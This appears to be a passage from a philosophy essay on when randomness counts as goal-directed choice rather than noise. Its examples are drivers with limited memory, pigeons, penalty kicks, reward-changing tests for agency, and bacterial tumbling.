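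Among devices without memory, the fair coin is uniquely optimal for the driver's task. This matters for Biehl's proposal because the theorem had seemed to exclude the coin. Once we allow for limited memory, we can attribute a goal of its own even to a source of noise.

### Why limited memory favours randomness

Icard (2019) argues in *Why Be Random?* that cases like the driver's are common. On Icard's view, the averaging argument against random policies holds for an agent with unlimited memory and probabilities for everything that matters. Someone who must decide before working out those probabilities may reasonably choose at random if that looks like the best option so far. Finite memory is a stronger reason to randomize, because it applies even to an agent who needs no time or effort to work out the best policy.

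One of his examples is a driver who will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign, there is a one in ten chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket for not stopping costs 20. Stopping *K* times costs 1.1^*K* in wear on the car, so each stop does more damage than the last. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip any three signs, for an expected cost of about 27.1, but the driver must keep count to follow it. For a driver with no memory of past stops, the expected cost is about 28.1 if he always stops and about 71 if he never does. If he skips each sign at random with a probability of 0.1, it is about 27.4, almost as low as under the best plan.

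Randomness can also help a system learn. Suppose a device has to guess whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, and its memory has only two states, one for each guess. The best fixed rule is to start with 99% and change to 90% for good after the first tail. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but after 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly produced a tail by then. If each head also gives the device a roughly 3% chance of returning to its first guess, it can recover from a mistaken change and will be right at least 77% of the time in the long run.

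Pigeons seem to use randomness in a similar way. In experiments by Machado (1993), pigeons pecked a left key (L) or a right key (R), and food was more likely the more evenly their pecks covered all sequences of a given length. For single pecks, alternating between the keys is best, and pigeons routinely learned to do it. For pairs, they learned to repeat LLRR. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect solution is to repeat LLLRLRRR, and no pigeon learned it. Almost all instead pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from tossing a coin. Over a long run, random pecking covers the sequences almost as evenly, and it requires no memory of earlier pecks.

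### Penalty kicks

Facing an opponent is another reason to be unpredictable. In a penalty kick, the goalkeeper wants to dive the way the ball goes, and the kicker wants to shoot the other way. Game theorists call this kind of game "matching pennies". Its only equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own, is for both to choose left or right with equal probability.

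At the equilibrium, a player has no reason to prefer choosing at random, because left and right are equally good. A goalkeeper who thinks the kicker even slightly more likely to shoot left should dive left. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that choosing at random is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences. The case for choosing at random is clearer if the kicker can learn the goalkeeper's policy before shooting. The kicker will then shoot to the side where the goalkeeper dives less often, so diving each way half the time gives the best chance of a save.

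Matching pennies also causes trouble for a test that changes a system's rewards. Suppose that a save is worth 1 to the goalkeeper and a goal is worth 1 to the kicker. If we make a save on the left worth 4, the goalkeeper's policy is the same at the new equilibrium, though we might expect more dives to the left. If the goalkeeper dives left with probability *p*, a shot to the left scores with probability 1 − *p* and a shot to the right with probability *p*. The kicker is willing to vary only if these are equal, so *p* must still be 1/2. The kicker's policy changes instead. If *q* is the probability of a shot to the left, the goalkeeper is indifferent when 4*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* falls from 1/2 to 1/5.

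Each player's equilibrium policy thus depends on the *other* player's payoffs. An experimenter who raised the goalkeeper's reward and waited for both players to reach equilibrium would see no change in the goalkeeper's policy, and might wrongly conclude that the goalkeeper doesn't respond to consequences.

A stronger change avoids the mistake. Suppose that a save is again worth 1 on either side, but the goalkeeper also gets a bonus for diving left, whether or not there is a save. With a bonus of 0.5, the goalkeeper still dives left half the time, and the kicker shoots left one time in four. A bonus of 2 makes diving left better whatever the kicker does, so the goalkeeper always dives left. The change in reward has to be large enough to make one move dominant in this way. The full procedure in *Discovering Agents* instead holds the kicker's policy fixed. If the kicker keeps shooting left half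 the time, making saves on the left worth 4 is enough to change what the goalkeeper does.

### What separates chosen randomness from noise

On the road, the absent-minded driver behaves exactly like a biased coin that says "continue" two times in three. Measuring how the driver's actions depend on perceptions doesn't help, because both exits look the same and the mutual information is zero for the driver and the coin alike. The difference appears only when we change the payoffs. If the motel is worth *x* instead of 1, the best probability of continuing is

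*p* = 2/(4 − *x*)

for *x* up to 2, and 1 after that. A driver who planned the trip well would continue half the time if the motel were worth nothing, four times in five if it were worth 1.5, and always if it were worth 2 or more. The coin would keep its bias.

The driver's goal explains the probability of turning off at each exit, but not why the driver turns off at one exit rather than the other. If the driver's behavior were mere noise, a goal would explain neither. This supports Biehl's idea that goals connect perceptions with actions, but here the connection is made when the driver chooses a policy. The driver had to learn the payoffs to make that choice, and could then follow the policy without learning anything from the exits.

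Evidence from human experiments fits this account. People asked to produce random sequences usually produce obvious patterns, such as too few long runs of the same choice. But Rapoport and Budescu (1992), whose experiment Icard describes, found that people playing against each other for money produced sequences that passed fairly strict tests of randomness. Like the pigeons, they chose more randomly when randomness was rewarded, whereas a Parkinson's tremor doesn't depend on whether it is useful.

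The account also helps with O'Brien's example of a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80% chance of suppressing one of its desires and a 20% chance of acting on it. Neither its designer nor its surroundings determine which will happen, but she doubts that the computer itself is in control. If the 80% is fixed, chance makes the computer less predictable without giving it any control. The computer would have a better claim to control if it adjusted the percentage based on what happened when it acted on the desire before.

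Whether a single random move counts as an action still depends on where we draw the boundary between the driver and the surroundings. If the driver obeys a coin that counts as part of the surroundings, the driver only copies it and doesn't act in Biehl's sense. If the coin counts as part of the driver, each toss is an action. In both cases the driver chose to use a coin with that bias. Icard remarks that people who leave a decision to chance give up some authorship of the result, and are often reluctant to do so when the stakes are high and morally serious.

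The source of the randomness doesn't matter either. Icard cites evidence that neurons in the cortex have fairly reliable average firing rates, while their exact firing pattern is best modelled as random. Whether animals can use this randomness for their own ends is an open question. If they can, the same kind of physical event may be noise in one case and part of a policy in another.

The bacterium *E. coli* is a harder case. It swims in a straight line, tumbles, and then swims off in a random direction. When it perceives that food is becoming more plentiful along its path, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the food. If food became harmful, a single bacterium would probably go on swimming towards it, and only its descendants could evolve a different rule. Its random tumbling serves a goal in the same way as the thermostat's rule does, except that it was produced by natural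 selection instead of designers. But unlike the thermostat, the bacterium has to reach its goal to stay alive, so Jonas would count it as having a purpose of its own.
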